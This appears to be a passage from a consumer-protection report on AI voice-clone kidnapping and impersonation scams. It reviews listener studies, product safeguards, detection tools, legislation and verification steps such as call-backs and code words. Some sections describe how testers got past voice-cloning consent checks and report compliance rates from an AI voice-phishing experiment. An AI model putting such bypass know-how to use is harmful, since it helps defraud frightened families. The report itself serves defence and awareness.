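Other studies used longer samples. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* used about one minute per speaker, and others have used up to four minutes. None of these studies reported testing whether a clone made from three seconds of audio fools as many people as one made from three minutes.

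### Crying and panic

There is much less evidence on whether clones can cry convincingly. The main experiments used ordinary speech, most of it read aloud. For *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) also removed breaths and other noises from their recordings, and a sob consists largely of such sounds.

A small Spanish experiment suggests that clones are less convincing when they imitate spontaneous speech. In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025) played real and cloned clips to 28 Spanish speakers. The listeners identified 71% of the clones that imitated celebrities in Spanish interviews, but only 51% of those that imitated people reading Spanish audiobooks. The researchers had expected this because people talking freely hesitate and break off words, which software has trouble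 copying. The same may apply to crying, which is even less like reading aloud.

But a scammer may not need to reproduce crying well. Few parents clearly remember how their adult daughter sounds when she is terrified, so they may not notice if the clone gets it wrong. An accomplice could also do the sobbing and use voice conversion to make it sound like the daughter. Newer software may handle emotion better than the products in these experiments.

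In one test, a cloned voice playing a sister in distress was the most effective of several scam calls, according to *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Its compliance rate was 36.1%, counting people who were unsure as well as those who said yes. A donation scam with a human voice reached 32.6%, and a human-voiced "grandma" scam 24.1%. The calls told different stories, so the small lead over the donation scam may have come from the story rather than the clone.

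### Consumer Reports' test of six products

In March 2025, Consumer Reports published a test of how well six voice-cloning products guard against misuse. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio, without any special access. They succeeded easily with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, according to Brookman. These products only required users to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the legal right to clone the voice, which would not deter a scammer.

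Descript and Resemble AI had stronger checks. Brookman told the senators that both required the customer to speak a specific phrase. NBC News' *AI can steal your voice, and there's not much you can do* instead says that Resemble AI required customers to record audio live rather than upload a file, and that the testers easily got around this. NBC called Descript's recorded consent statement "somewhat effective", but IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that Consumer Reports thought people could easily bypass that too. The usual summary, that four of the six products lacked meaningful safeguards, therefore makes the other two sound safer than these reports suggest.

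Consumer Reports also looked at what information the companies collected from customers. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked for no more than a name and an email address, and all four offered custom clones for free, according to NBC. ElevenLabs charged $5 and Resemble AI $1. Consumer Reports recommended that companies collect card details, because even a small card payment can help police trace a clip to a customer. Descript had the best consent check but did not ask for card details.

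The test didn't measure how many people the clones would fool. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) covered the results and also quoted Rahul Sood, an executive at Pindrop, as saying that the believability of fake voices had "fundamentally changed". Sood may be right, but he wasn't talking about this test, and his company sells fraud detection.

It is unclear how much the products have improved since then. Consumer Reports doesn't seem to have repeated the test, and Landes was still citing the four-out-of-six result as current after the Martinez call in May 2026. The result is reliable evidence of how easy cloning was in early 2025, a few months before the Dover call, but it was more than a year out of date by the time of the Martinez call.

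In *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, its summary of the findings, Consumer Reports urged companies to confirm the speaker's consent by technical means, such as having the speaker read out a unique script, which a scammer won't find in an old video. Consumer Reports also wants companies to add watermarks, hidden signals in the audio that software can detect, and to block phrases common in scams.

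Phrase blocking would probably do little against a call like the one in Martinez. The words Del Mastro remembers from the voice were mostly an apology and "I love you", which no company could block. The kidnapper made the threats and demands, presumably in his own voice.

### Senator Hassan's questions and the proposed law

Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED on 16 April 2026 to ask what they do to stop scammers. In the Consumer Reports test, the first three were among the four companies that relied on users' promises. The test did not include VEED.

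Hassan asked whether the companies verify consent before cloning a voice, watermark their audio and report criminals to the police, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*. She also asked how many violators they had caught and whether a banned user could return under a new account. Those questions are more useful than one about company policy, because almost every company forbids fraud in its terms of service. The companies' answers would show whether safeguards have improved since 2025, but none seem to have been published.

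In March 2026, Republican Tim Sheehy and Democrat Lisa Blunt Rochester introduced the AI Fraud Accountability Act in the Senate. The bill would make it a federal crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to defraud someone using a "digital impersonation", such as a cloned voice. It would apply to some crimes committed abroad, and the FTC could enforce it as a consumer protection law. It would also set up a working group to develop best practices for detecting and tracing fakes.

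The bill would probably make little difference to prosecutions of family impersonation, since prosecutors can already win long sentences without proving that a voice was fake, as in Stefano Zanetti's case. According to Biometric Update, the bill targets people who misuse clones and doesn't require companies to check consent.

In April 2026 the bill was with the Senate Commerce Committee. The United States still had no national law on deepfakes when the lawyer Matthew Ferraro testified to the Senate Aging Committee on 29 July (Ferraro (2026), in *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro*). If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

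The FTC has a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies. It proposed extending the rule to cover impersonating individuals but had not adopted the extension when Ferraro testified.

Consumer Reports argues that products with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection law. But the FTC has become less willing to hold toolmakers responsible for what their customers do. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake reviews, as Winters noted in written testimony. A cloning company that relies on a tick box is probably now less likely to face action from the agency.

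### Telling a clone from the real speaker

Barrington and colleagues asked people whether two clips came from the same person and, separately, whether a single clip was real or AI-generated. News reports sometimes confuse the two results.

In the identity test, 304 people listened to pairs of clips and judged whether both were the same person. The researchers didn't tell them that some of the voices were AI-generated. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener judged them to be the same person 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for real clips of two people with similar voices.

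A separate group of 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did better on longer clips, so a clone may be harder to spot when someone hears only a few words on the phone.

The identity question is closer to what happens in a distress scam. A mother who picks up the phone wonders whether the caller is her daughter, and may not think of AI. She has to rely on memory, while the people in the experiment could compare two recordings directly, but she knows her daughter's voice far better than they knew either speaker's.

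These figures also help estimate whether a parent convinced by a scam call heard a clone or an actor. In the experiment, listeners accepted a clone about 7.5 times as often as a similar-sounding stranger. If that ratio held for scam calls, and criminals used clones in about 12% of them, a convinced parent would be equally likely to have heard either. Above 12%, a clone would be more likely. Nobody knows the real percentage, and the ratio is probably smaller when the voice is sobbing, because sobbing makes an actor harder to tell from the real child.

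### Telling real voices from AI

Newer experiments have mostly tested whether people can tell if a voice is real. In an experiment by Lavan and colleagues, 50 people heard 40 human voices and a clone of each, made from about four minutes of speech. They labeled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a second experiment, 50 more people could also barely tell the two apart, labeling 70% of the clones and 72% of the real voices as human.

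The largest of these studies, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game. The players caught 71% of fakes overall but only 61% of those from commercial products, almost exactly the rate Barrington and colleagues found for ElevenLabs clones.

| Study | Listeners | Fake voices | Fakes taken for real | Real voices taken for fake |
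|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | Clones of 220 people | 39% | 33% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | 50 | Clones of 40 people | 42% caught, 58% taken for real | 38% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and generic AI voices | 50 | Clones of the same 40 people | 70% | 28% |
| López-Jareño and colleagues, Spanish interviews | 28 | Clones of 10 celebrities | 29% | 23% |
| López-Jareño and colleagues, Spanish audiobooks | 28 | Clones of 10 readers | 49% | 37% |
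| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | Output of 138 speech systems | 29% | 36% |

The last column matters because some calls from relatives in trouble are genuine, and a suspicious listener might hang up on one. Müller and Choong found that players judged 36% of real voices to be fake, up from 27% in a similar game in 2021, while they caught about as many fakes as before. They conclude that people have become more suspicious of all recordings.

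A little training doesn't seem to help much. Players in the game improved from 67% correct in their first five rounds to 71% after fifteen, even though they learned the right answer after each round. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake voices but didn't improve their ability to spot the fakes.

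Only a few researchers have tested voices in scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) had people and software read the same scripts about bank, tax, lottery and prize scams, in calm and urgent versions. The 22 listeners correctly judged whether a voice was human or AI only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. But the study was very small, with only 16 clips, and the AI voices didn't imitate anyone in particular, so it is weak evidence of how well people can spot a clone of a relative's voice.

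### Voices that listeners know

The closest test to the real scam is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), which involved only 14 people, in seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair let researchers clone their voice, and the other received a scam call in that voice from a number they trusted. The researchers found the combination of voice and number "highly persuasive". Their summary gives no success rate and doesn't separate the effect of the voice from that of the number. The study is still good evidence that a cloned voice on the phone can persuade someone who knows the speaker.

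The evidence is mixed on whether knowing a voice helps people spot a clone. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people spotted a clone of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases. López-Jareño and colleagues found that listeners scored 77% on celebrities whose voices they knew and 74% on those whose voices they didn't, a difference too small to be reliable in their sample. But they also cite an earlier survey of 200 people in which accuracy was about 50% for unfamiliar voices and 80% for familiar ones.

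In *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices* (2025), Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan cloned people's voices and had friends and strangers rate the clones and real recordings for qualities such as trustworthiness. Strangers tended to rate the clones above the recordings, while friends rated them the same or lower. That suggests friends notice small errors that strangers miss. But the researchers didn't ask anyone to detect a fake, and a friend who finds a voice slightly less trustworthy may still believe it.

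I expect a mother listening in calm conditions would be better at spotting a clone of her daughter's voice than the strangers in most of these experiments were. She has spoken to her daughter for decades, so she knows that voice far better than most listeners know a professor's or a celebrity's. But none of these experiments tested parents with clones of their own children in distress, because doing so would be cruel.

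### Older listeners and phone lines

The evidence on age is mixed. Barrington and colleagues found that age had no effect among listeners aged 18 to 77, but the listeners' average age was 35. Müller and Choong also found no trend with age, although their analysis stopped at 49. Older players did worse in the 2021 version of Müller and Choong's game, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). These studies provide little evidence about people in their eighties, who were among the main targets of the Montreal callers.

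Hearing loss could affect people's ability to spot a clone more than age does. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) notes that research on detecting deepfakes has largely overlooked hearing loss, though about 15% of American adults report some trouble hearing. Lavan and colleagues accepted only people who reported no hearing difficulties, and López-Jareño and colleagues excluded people with hearing impairments.

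Most of these experiments also used clearer sound than a phone line carries, and the detail lost on a call might have exposed a clone. Noise may even give clones an advantage, since the Acoustical Society of America describes research in which people found cloned voices easier to understand than the originals.

Most participants also knew that some of the voices were fake, and they had nothing to do but listen. Barrington and colleagues point out that people in real situations may pay less attention to the voice and so be easier to fool. A parent who has just been told that their child was kidnapped is an extreme example. These test conditions probably make the experiments underestimate the danger, while the use of strangers' voices probably makes them overestimate it. There is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

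### Software that detects clones

Software does better than people in the published tests, but the tests are easier than spotting a clone on a phone call. The detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their game was right 94.5% of the time. Its accuracy fell to about 84% on two newer families of speech systems. They built the detector themselves, so this wasn't an independent test, and the audio wasn't phone quality.

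ASVspoof, a series of research competitions on detecting fake speech, has included speech sent over phone lines, but the fakes came from older systems. Independent tests of whether detectors can spot today's commercial clones over an ordinary phone line are hard to find. Without such a test, it isn't safe to assume that a detector would have caught a clone in the Martinez call.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose a phone app wrongly flags 5% of genuine calls, and one call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice. The app would raise about 500 false alarms for every cloned call, and most people would soon turn it off. It would also have to listen to every call, which Barrington and colleagues see as a serious privacy problem.

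Watermarks would cause fewer false alarms, because the software would look for a signal that the cloning company had added. But Barrington and colleagues warn that scammers would switch to products that don't add one. Some of the researchers have a commercial interest in this field. Farid co-founded a company that develops detection tools, and Müller also works for Resemble AI.

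## The checks that were advised and how they hold up

People can't reliably tell a cloned voice from a real one on the phone, so the most useful advice is to check the caller's story. The FBI and the FTC both recommend checking with the relative, but their other advice differs, and news reports can make it seem that all of it came from the FBI.

### Who advised what

The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) is a general notice on AI fraud that covers voice clones. The bureau tells families to agree on a secret word or phrase, listen closely to a caller's tone and choice of words, and limit the pictures and recordings of themselves that they post. It also tells people to hang up, look up the number and call back, but this advice is about callers who claim to represent a bank or other organization.

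In its December 2025 notice on virtual kidnapping, the FBI said families should always try to contact the relative "before considering paying any ransom demand". It didn't say which number to use, or what to do if the caller forbids the attempt.

The FTC (2023) had already given clearer instructions. It told people not to trust the voice, to call the relative on a number they know is correct, and to try another relative or a friend if nobody answers. The post doesn't recommend a code word, but several readers suggested one in the comments, so someone skimming the page could credit the idea to the agency.

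In June 2026, Click2Houston attributed the call-back check to "authorities" and the list of warning signs to consumer protection experts. The American Bankers Association, a trade group, gave the fullest set of steps a month later in *Testimony of Paul Benda* (Benda, 2026), written for the Senate Aging Committee.

| Step | FBI notices | FTC, 2023 | Click2Houston, June 2026 | Benda, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
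| Contact the relative | 2025 | Yes, on a known number | Yes, credited to "authorities" | Yes |
| Try another relative or a friend | No | Yes, if the relative can't be reached | No | Yes |
| Agree on a code word | 2024 and 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| Ask a private question | No | No | No | Yes |
| Listen for an odd voice or wording | 2024 | No | Yes, credited to experts | Calls such clues less reliable |
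| Limit what you post | 2024 | No | No | No |
| Be wary of payments that are hard to reverse | 2024, for payments to strangers | Yes | Yes, credited to experts | Yes |

### Calling the relative on a known number

The call-back check works even against a perfect voice clone, because it doesn't depend on how the caller sounds. If a mother dials the number she has saved for her daughter, her daughter's phone rings, even if the scammer spoofed that number. Calling a number the caller supplied is useless as a check, because an accomplice can answer it.

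People rarely think to ask their own children to prove who they are on the phone. Jennifer DeStefano, the Arizona mother who was sure she had heard her daughter on a kidnapping call, asked senators how often they had done so and gave her own answer, "more than likely, never", according to The Daily Wire's *Mom Tells Senate Terrifying Story Of Ransom Plot Using AI To Simulate*.

The relative may also not pick up, but this is only weak evidence of a kidnapping. A daughter may miss a call because she is in class or on a plane, and her mother may take the silence as proof that kidnappers have the phone. Suppose that one ransom call in 1,000 is genuine, a real hostage never answers, and this daughter normally misses three calls in ten. One unanswered call then raises the chance of a real kidnapping from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 300. These numbers are invented, but the increase will be small for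 anyone who often misses calls.

The FTC next advises contacting other people, which is most useful when they can find the relative in person, such as a receptionist or roommate. Families could save a workplace or roommate's number in advance, since a frightened parent may not manage to look one up.

Location sharing, which the Del Mastros now use, can show that a daughter's phone is at her office. That is reassuring, but a parent who believes the kidnapping claim may assume that she left the phone behind. If the relative really is missing, as in Calgary and Indore, a call-back can't show whether the claim is true, and the family needs the police.

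### The call to Jennifer DeStefano

Someone else can try the relative while the victim keeps the caller talking. DeStefano paid nothing largely because other parents did this for her.

On Friday 20 January 2023, DeStefano was arriving at a dance studio in Scottsdale, where her younger daughter, Aubrey, had a rehearsal. Her 15-year-old, Brianna, was with her father at a ski resort 110 miles away. Karimi reports in *‘Mom, these bad men have me’*, a 2023 CNN story, that DeStefano nearly ignored the call from an unknown number but answered because she feared a medical emergency.

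DeStefano heard a girl sobbing that she had "messed up", and then a man telling the girl to lie down and put her head back. She thought rescuers were taking her daughter, Brianna, off the mountain. The man then said he had Brianna, and he demanded $1 million. He threatened to drug her and leave her in Mexico if DeStefano called the police or anyone else.

DeStefano ran into the studio screaming for help, and one mother called 911. DeStefano asked Aubrey, who was 13, to phone Brianna or their father, but Aubrey could hear the threats and was shaking and crying. Another mother took Aubrey's phone and made the calls. Meanwhile DeStefano muted her own phone to talk to the people around her. When she unmuted it, she apologized and said she was trying to work out how to get the money, which gave the caller a reason for the silences.

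The 911 dispatcher recognized the fraud immediately. In the recording Karimi quotes, the dispatcher calls it "a very popular scam" and asks whether the scammer wants gift cards. DeStefano later testified that the mother who called 911 said the service knew of an AI scam that copies a loved one's voice. The dispatcher may have mentioned AI too, but the quoted words would fit any virtual kidnapping.

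The dispatcher's warning didn't convince DeStefano, who told the senators she was "very sure of her voice and very sure of her cries", according to The Independent's *Mother testifies about fearing her daughter was kidnapped after AI voice scam*. One of the mothers reached DeStefano's husband, who found Brianna in bed, and Brianna then spoke to her mother on another phone. The man still insisted he had Brianna, and DeStefano hung up. The call lasted less than four minutes, according to the television station LEX 18.

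Reports differ on what convinced DeStefano that her daughter Brianna was safe. Courthouse News credits a call from her husband, while Karimi describes someone handing her a phone with Brianna on the line. If Karimi's version is right, a helper should try to get the relative on the phone, because a parent who has just heard a child scream may not believe a stranger who says the child is safe.

The size of the demand also protected her, though the other mothers' speed probably mattered more. The man had come down to $50,000. They discussed a wire transfer, but he decided it would be traceable and told her to bring cash and get into a white van with a bag over her head. She couldn't have done that in four minutes, but even the $2,000 that Del Mastro first sent would have taken longer than that.

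Nobody has shown that this call used AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's web page for the 13 June hearing, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023), lists DeStefano as a victim of an "AI Deepfake Kidnapping", but Karimi reported that law enforcement had not verified the use of AI. Hany Farid, a Berkeley computer scientist who later worked on one of the main listening experiments, told her that as far as he knew, software at the time couldn't clone a voice with the emotion of a terrified child, though he couldn't rule it out. An accomplice or a stock recording of a girl screaming is therefore a better explanation for this call than it would be for the same call in 2026.

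### When the caller forbids hanging up

Del Mastro also had someone nearby who could have made the call, but she only mouthed the caller's story to her husband and didn't ask him to check it. A note reading "Call Sarah" would have made no sound and could have ended the fraud before she left the house.

Siobhan Johnson, an FBI spokesperson in Chicago, gave Karimi similar advice in 2023. She suggested stalling the caller, writing a note asking someone else in the house to call 911, and having another person try to reach the relative. Most of this is missing from the FBI's written notices, although it is probably the most practical advice for a victim who is afraid to hang up.

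A victim who is alone can usually text a friend from the same phone without ending the call. In a shop, she can show a note to a cashier. She could also hang up, but neither the FBI's notices nor the FTC's post discusses whether that is safe when the caller is threatening a hostage.

Benda calls an order to stay on the line "a powerful warning sign", and the television station KTVZ quoted similar advice in its report on DeStefano. The sign is less useful when the caller claims a kidnapping than when the caller claims an arrest, because a real kidnapper might also forbid other calls. There is still a good argument for hanging up, since mobile calls often drop and a kidnapper who wants money has good reason to ring back. But few parents will find that convincing while a child seems to be screaming, so it is better to send someone else a silent message first.

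### Code words

A code word can expose a clone that sounds perfect, because a recording of Brianna's voice doesn't contain a word that the family has never posted or said in public. The victim can also use it without hanging up. Johnson suggested telling the supposed kidnapper to ask the child for the password.

The caller may refuse, or say that the child can't talk. A refusal should make the parent more suspicious, since a real kidnapper would normally want to show that he has the child, but it doesn't prove that the caller is lying. Saying that the child can't talk would have sounded odd in Martinez, where the caller put "Sarah" on the line twice.

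Panic is the more serious problem, because the parent may forget to ask for the safe word and the relative may forget what it is. StaySafeOnline, a cybersecurity awareness site, recommends practicing the word and testing it regularly. Dan Woods, a security executive and former law enforcement officer, has rehearsed one with his daughters, though he admits to being "a little over the top" about safety, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Should you have a family ‘safe word’ against AI voice-spoofing scams?*. Most families won't hold drills, but a grandparent can write the word on a card beside the phone, where a caller in another country can't see it.

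A missing code word shouldn't count as proof of fraud. A granddaughter with a concussion could easily forget it, and her grandfather would be making a bad mistake if he hung up on her. If the caller doesn't give the word, the family should call back or send someone to check. The right word is much stronger evidence that the caller is genuine, provided that the family has kept it secret and the grandfather didn't say it first.

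One reader who commented on the FTC's post had agreed on a code sentence with her grandsons after several "Grandma" calls. She wrote that callers now hang up when she asks for it, though this is only one person's report.

### Questions that only the relative could answer

Many families have never agreed on a code word, but they can still ask a private question, which needs no preparation. Benda suggests one whose answer isn't on social media or in public records. Even a scammer speaking live through cloning software would have to guess the answer.

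Another FTC reader asked a supposed grandchild when he had last spoken to his grandmother, who had been dead for several years. The caller said they had spoken two weeks ago. The trick worked because the question implied that she was alive, which a real grandchild would have corrected. It might fail against a caller who had researched the family, since Benda says criminals use obituaries, among other sources.

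Other readers proposed asking for the mother's first name or the number of brothers and sisters. As one reply pointed out, that information may be online, and confirming a correct guess tells the scammer more about the family. A better question is about something small and recent, such as what the victim and the relative ate when they last met. The victim should also make the caller guess a name by asking "Which grandson is this?" rather than supply one by asking "Is that you, Michael?"

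The Post Millennial quoted advice to ask a supposed kidnapper "a bunch of questions" about the hostage's background. That may expose a caller who dialed at random. But a real kidnapper who had grabbed a stranger wouldn't know the answers either, so it is more useful to question the relative than the caller.

### Listening for a strange voice

The FBI's advice to listen closely is hard to reconcile with the FTC's advice not to trust the voice. Ferraro, the lawyer who testified alongside Benda, also recommends listening to tone, intonation and word choice, and hanging up when in doubt. Benda accepts that unnatural speech can still be a clue but thinks it is becoming less reliable. He argues that good advice shouldn't require people to become deepfake experts.

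Benda has the better argument. Most listeners in the experiments mistook a clone for the person it copied, even though they weren't frightened. DeStefano's description shows how hard such clues are to use. She told Karimi that Brianna is "not a screamer" and tries to contain her feelings, yet Karimi describes the voice as yelling and screaming. If that description is accurate, the screaming could have been a warning. But DeStefano remembered the crying as matching her daughter's, and a parent could reasonably expect a kidnapped child to behave out of character.

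Listening for odd details works better with a recording. Another FTC reader described a voicemail in which a friend seemed to be in jail in Mexico. The voice sounded authentic but had a metallic echo, and the speaker swore and kept repeating "ya know", which the friend never did. These details prompted the reader to call the friend, who was at work. The danger is that a parent who hears nothing odd will treat that as a reason to pay.

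### Posting less online

Limiting public recordings should make cloning harder, but one short clip may be enough, and other people post clips too. For example, a teenager who makes her own accounts private can still appear in her school's videos.

DeStefano never worked out where criminals could have found Brianna's voice. Karimi reported that Brianna had a private TikTok account and a public Instagram account with videos from ski races. The Daily Wire wrote that she had no public social media accounts but had given interviews for school and sports. Either way, some audio was public, though the caller would not have needed it if an actor played Brianna.

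Private accounts also only protect people who are careful about whom they let in. In the survey described in AARP's *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* (2026), 13% of respondents said they accept friend requests from people they don't know.

Keeping personal details offline may do more good than keeping voice recordings offline. Johnson advised against posting about upcoming trips, because a mother can't call a daughter who is on a plane to check that she is fine. Keeping trips private protects the call-back check, whether the scammer uses an actor or a cloned voice. Still, someone who has already posted hundreds of videos would probably gain more from agreeing on a code word than from deleting the videos.

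### Refusing the payment

If every other check has failed, refusing to pay is the last chance to stop the fraud. The FTC treats requests for wire transfers, cryptocurrency and gift card numbers as possible signs of a scam because the money is hard to get back. Benda adds cash couriers to the list.

The method of payment is a much better sign of fraud in a fake arrest than in a fake kidnapping. A court has no reason to send a driver to collect $15,000 in a box, so that request should have exposed the Dover fraud. But a parent would expect a kidnapper to want cash or cryptocurrency, so the demand may even make the story more believable.

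The FBI's wording also has a gap. In 2024 it told people not to send money to anyone they don't know or have met only online or by phone, but a grandmother paying bail thinks she is helping her grandson. It would be clearer to tell her not to pay in these ways for any relative until someone has spoken to that relative through another channel.

Bank staff can help if the customer tells them the truth. Benda says banks train employees to notice urgency, secrecy, unusual withdrawals and customers getting instructions over the phone. An instruction to mislead the bank, like the one Sharon Brightwell received, is itself a good reason to stop.

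### Whether people follow the advice

Figures for how many families have agreed on a code word are hard to find. AARP's survey of 1,696 adults covered other precautions, and 82% recognized a demand for gift cards in an urgent financial matter as a common scam tactic. That knowledge would not have helped Del Mastro or Brightwell, whose callers wanted money transfers and cash.

The survey also found that 21% of adults answer at least half of the calls they get from people they don't know. AARP recommends letting such calls go to voicemail. That is sensible for most calls, and a voicemail would also give the police a recording of the voice. But DeStefano answered because she thought a doctor or hospital might be calling, and parents with a child away from home will probably keep answering such calls.

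AP-NORC's poll *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (25 June 2026) shows why the checks have to be simple. People who see suspected scams every day won't investigate each one, but they will find it much easier to follow a family rule that applies only to urgent requests for money.

There is less evidence on whether the advice reduces losses. AARP writes that people who know about a specific scam are far less likely to engage with the scammer, but its article gives no figures. Benda says fraud alerts and other direct messages from banks are among the most effective tools. He cites a poll, commissioned by his association, in which 96% of people who had received an alert about suspicious activity found it valuable. The poll didn't measure whether the alerts reduced losses. The FBI's notices and the FTC's post don't cite any trial of the steps they recommend.

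The cases provide some evidence that contacting the relative helps. In Scottsdale, Dover and Gary Schildhorn's case in Pennsylvania, hearing from the real relative prevented any payment or stopped the next one. In Martinez, it exposed the fraud only after the money had gone. A trial would need to measure how many people would remember to check during a call, because these cases can't show that.

### After paying

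Victims should contact the company that moved the money immediately, even before they know exactly what happened. Benda says rapid reporting may improve the chance of stopping or recovering funds. For a bank transfer, victims should call the bank on the number printed on a card or statement. If the money went through a service such as MoneyGram, they need to call that service too, because the bank may be unable to stop a cash pickup.

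If a courier is on the way or has just left, the best first call is to the local police. A description of the car or a photo of its license plate could help them find the driver.

Victims should keep everything, including receipts, call logs, texts, voicemails and any photo the criminals sent. The FBI asks that complaints to IC3 include names, phone numbers and addresses, the date, amount and type of each payment, and details of the account or cryptocurrency address that received it. It also asks for a description of how the contact began and what the criminals told the victim to do. Writing this down the same day, with the supposed relative's exact words, helps because memories of a frightening call can change. Victims aged 60 or older who need help filing can call the Justice Department's Elder Justice Hotline at 1-833-FRAUD-11.

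Many people never report scams. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimates that scams cost American adults $68 billion in 2025, more than four times the losses reported in FTC complaint data. ConsumerAffairs, describing the same survey, says that more than half of victims told their bank, but only a small share went to the police or a federal agency. Many doubted they would get their money back or didn't know where to report the scam.

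Someone who has paid nothing may also get little help. DeStefano testified that the police called her case a prank call and said they could do nothing because no crime had been committed. The FBI still asks victims of virtual kidnapping scams to report them to IC3. A phone number from a failed attempt might link it to a case in which someone did pay.

The FBI's notices, the FTC's post and Benda's testimony don't give recovery rates by payment method, but the way each method works suggests a rough order. A bank transfer probably offers the best chance, because the receiving bank may still be able to freeze the money. A gift card company may be able to block a card if nobody has spent the balance. Cryptocurrency transfers are generally irreversible, although an exchange can sometimes freeze coins that reach an account it controls. A cash pickup leaves very little time to recover the money,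 as in the Martinez case. Cash handed to a courier is probably the hardest to recover unless the police find the courier quickly.

Victims who have lost money should also expect more calls. Benda describes criminals who pose as IC3 staff, lawyers or recovery services. They say they have found the stolen money and will return it once the victim pays a fee or tax.
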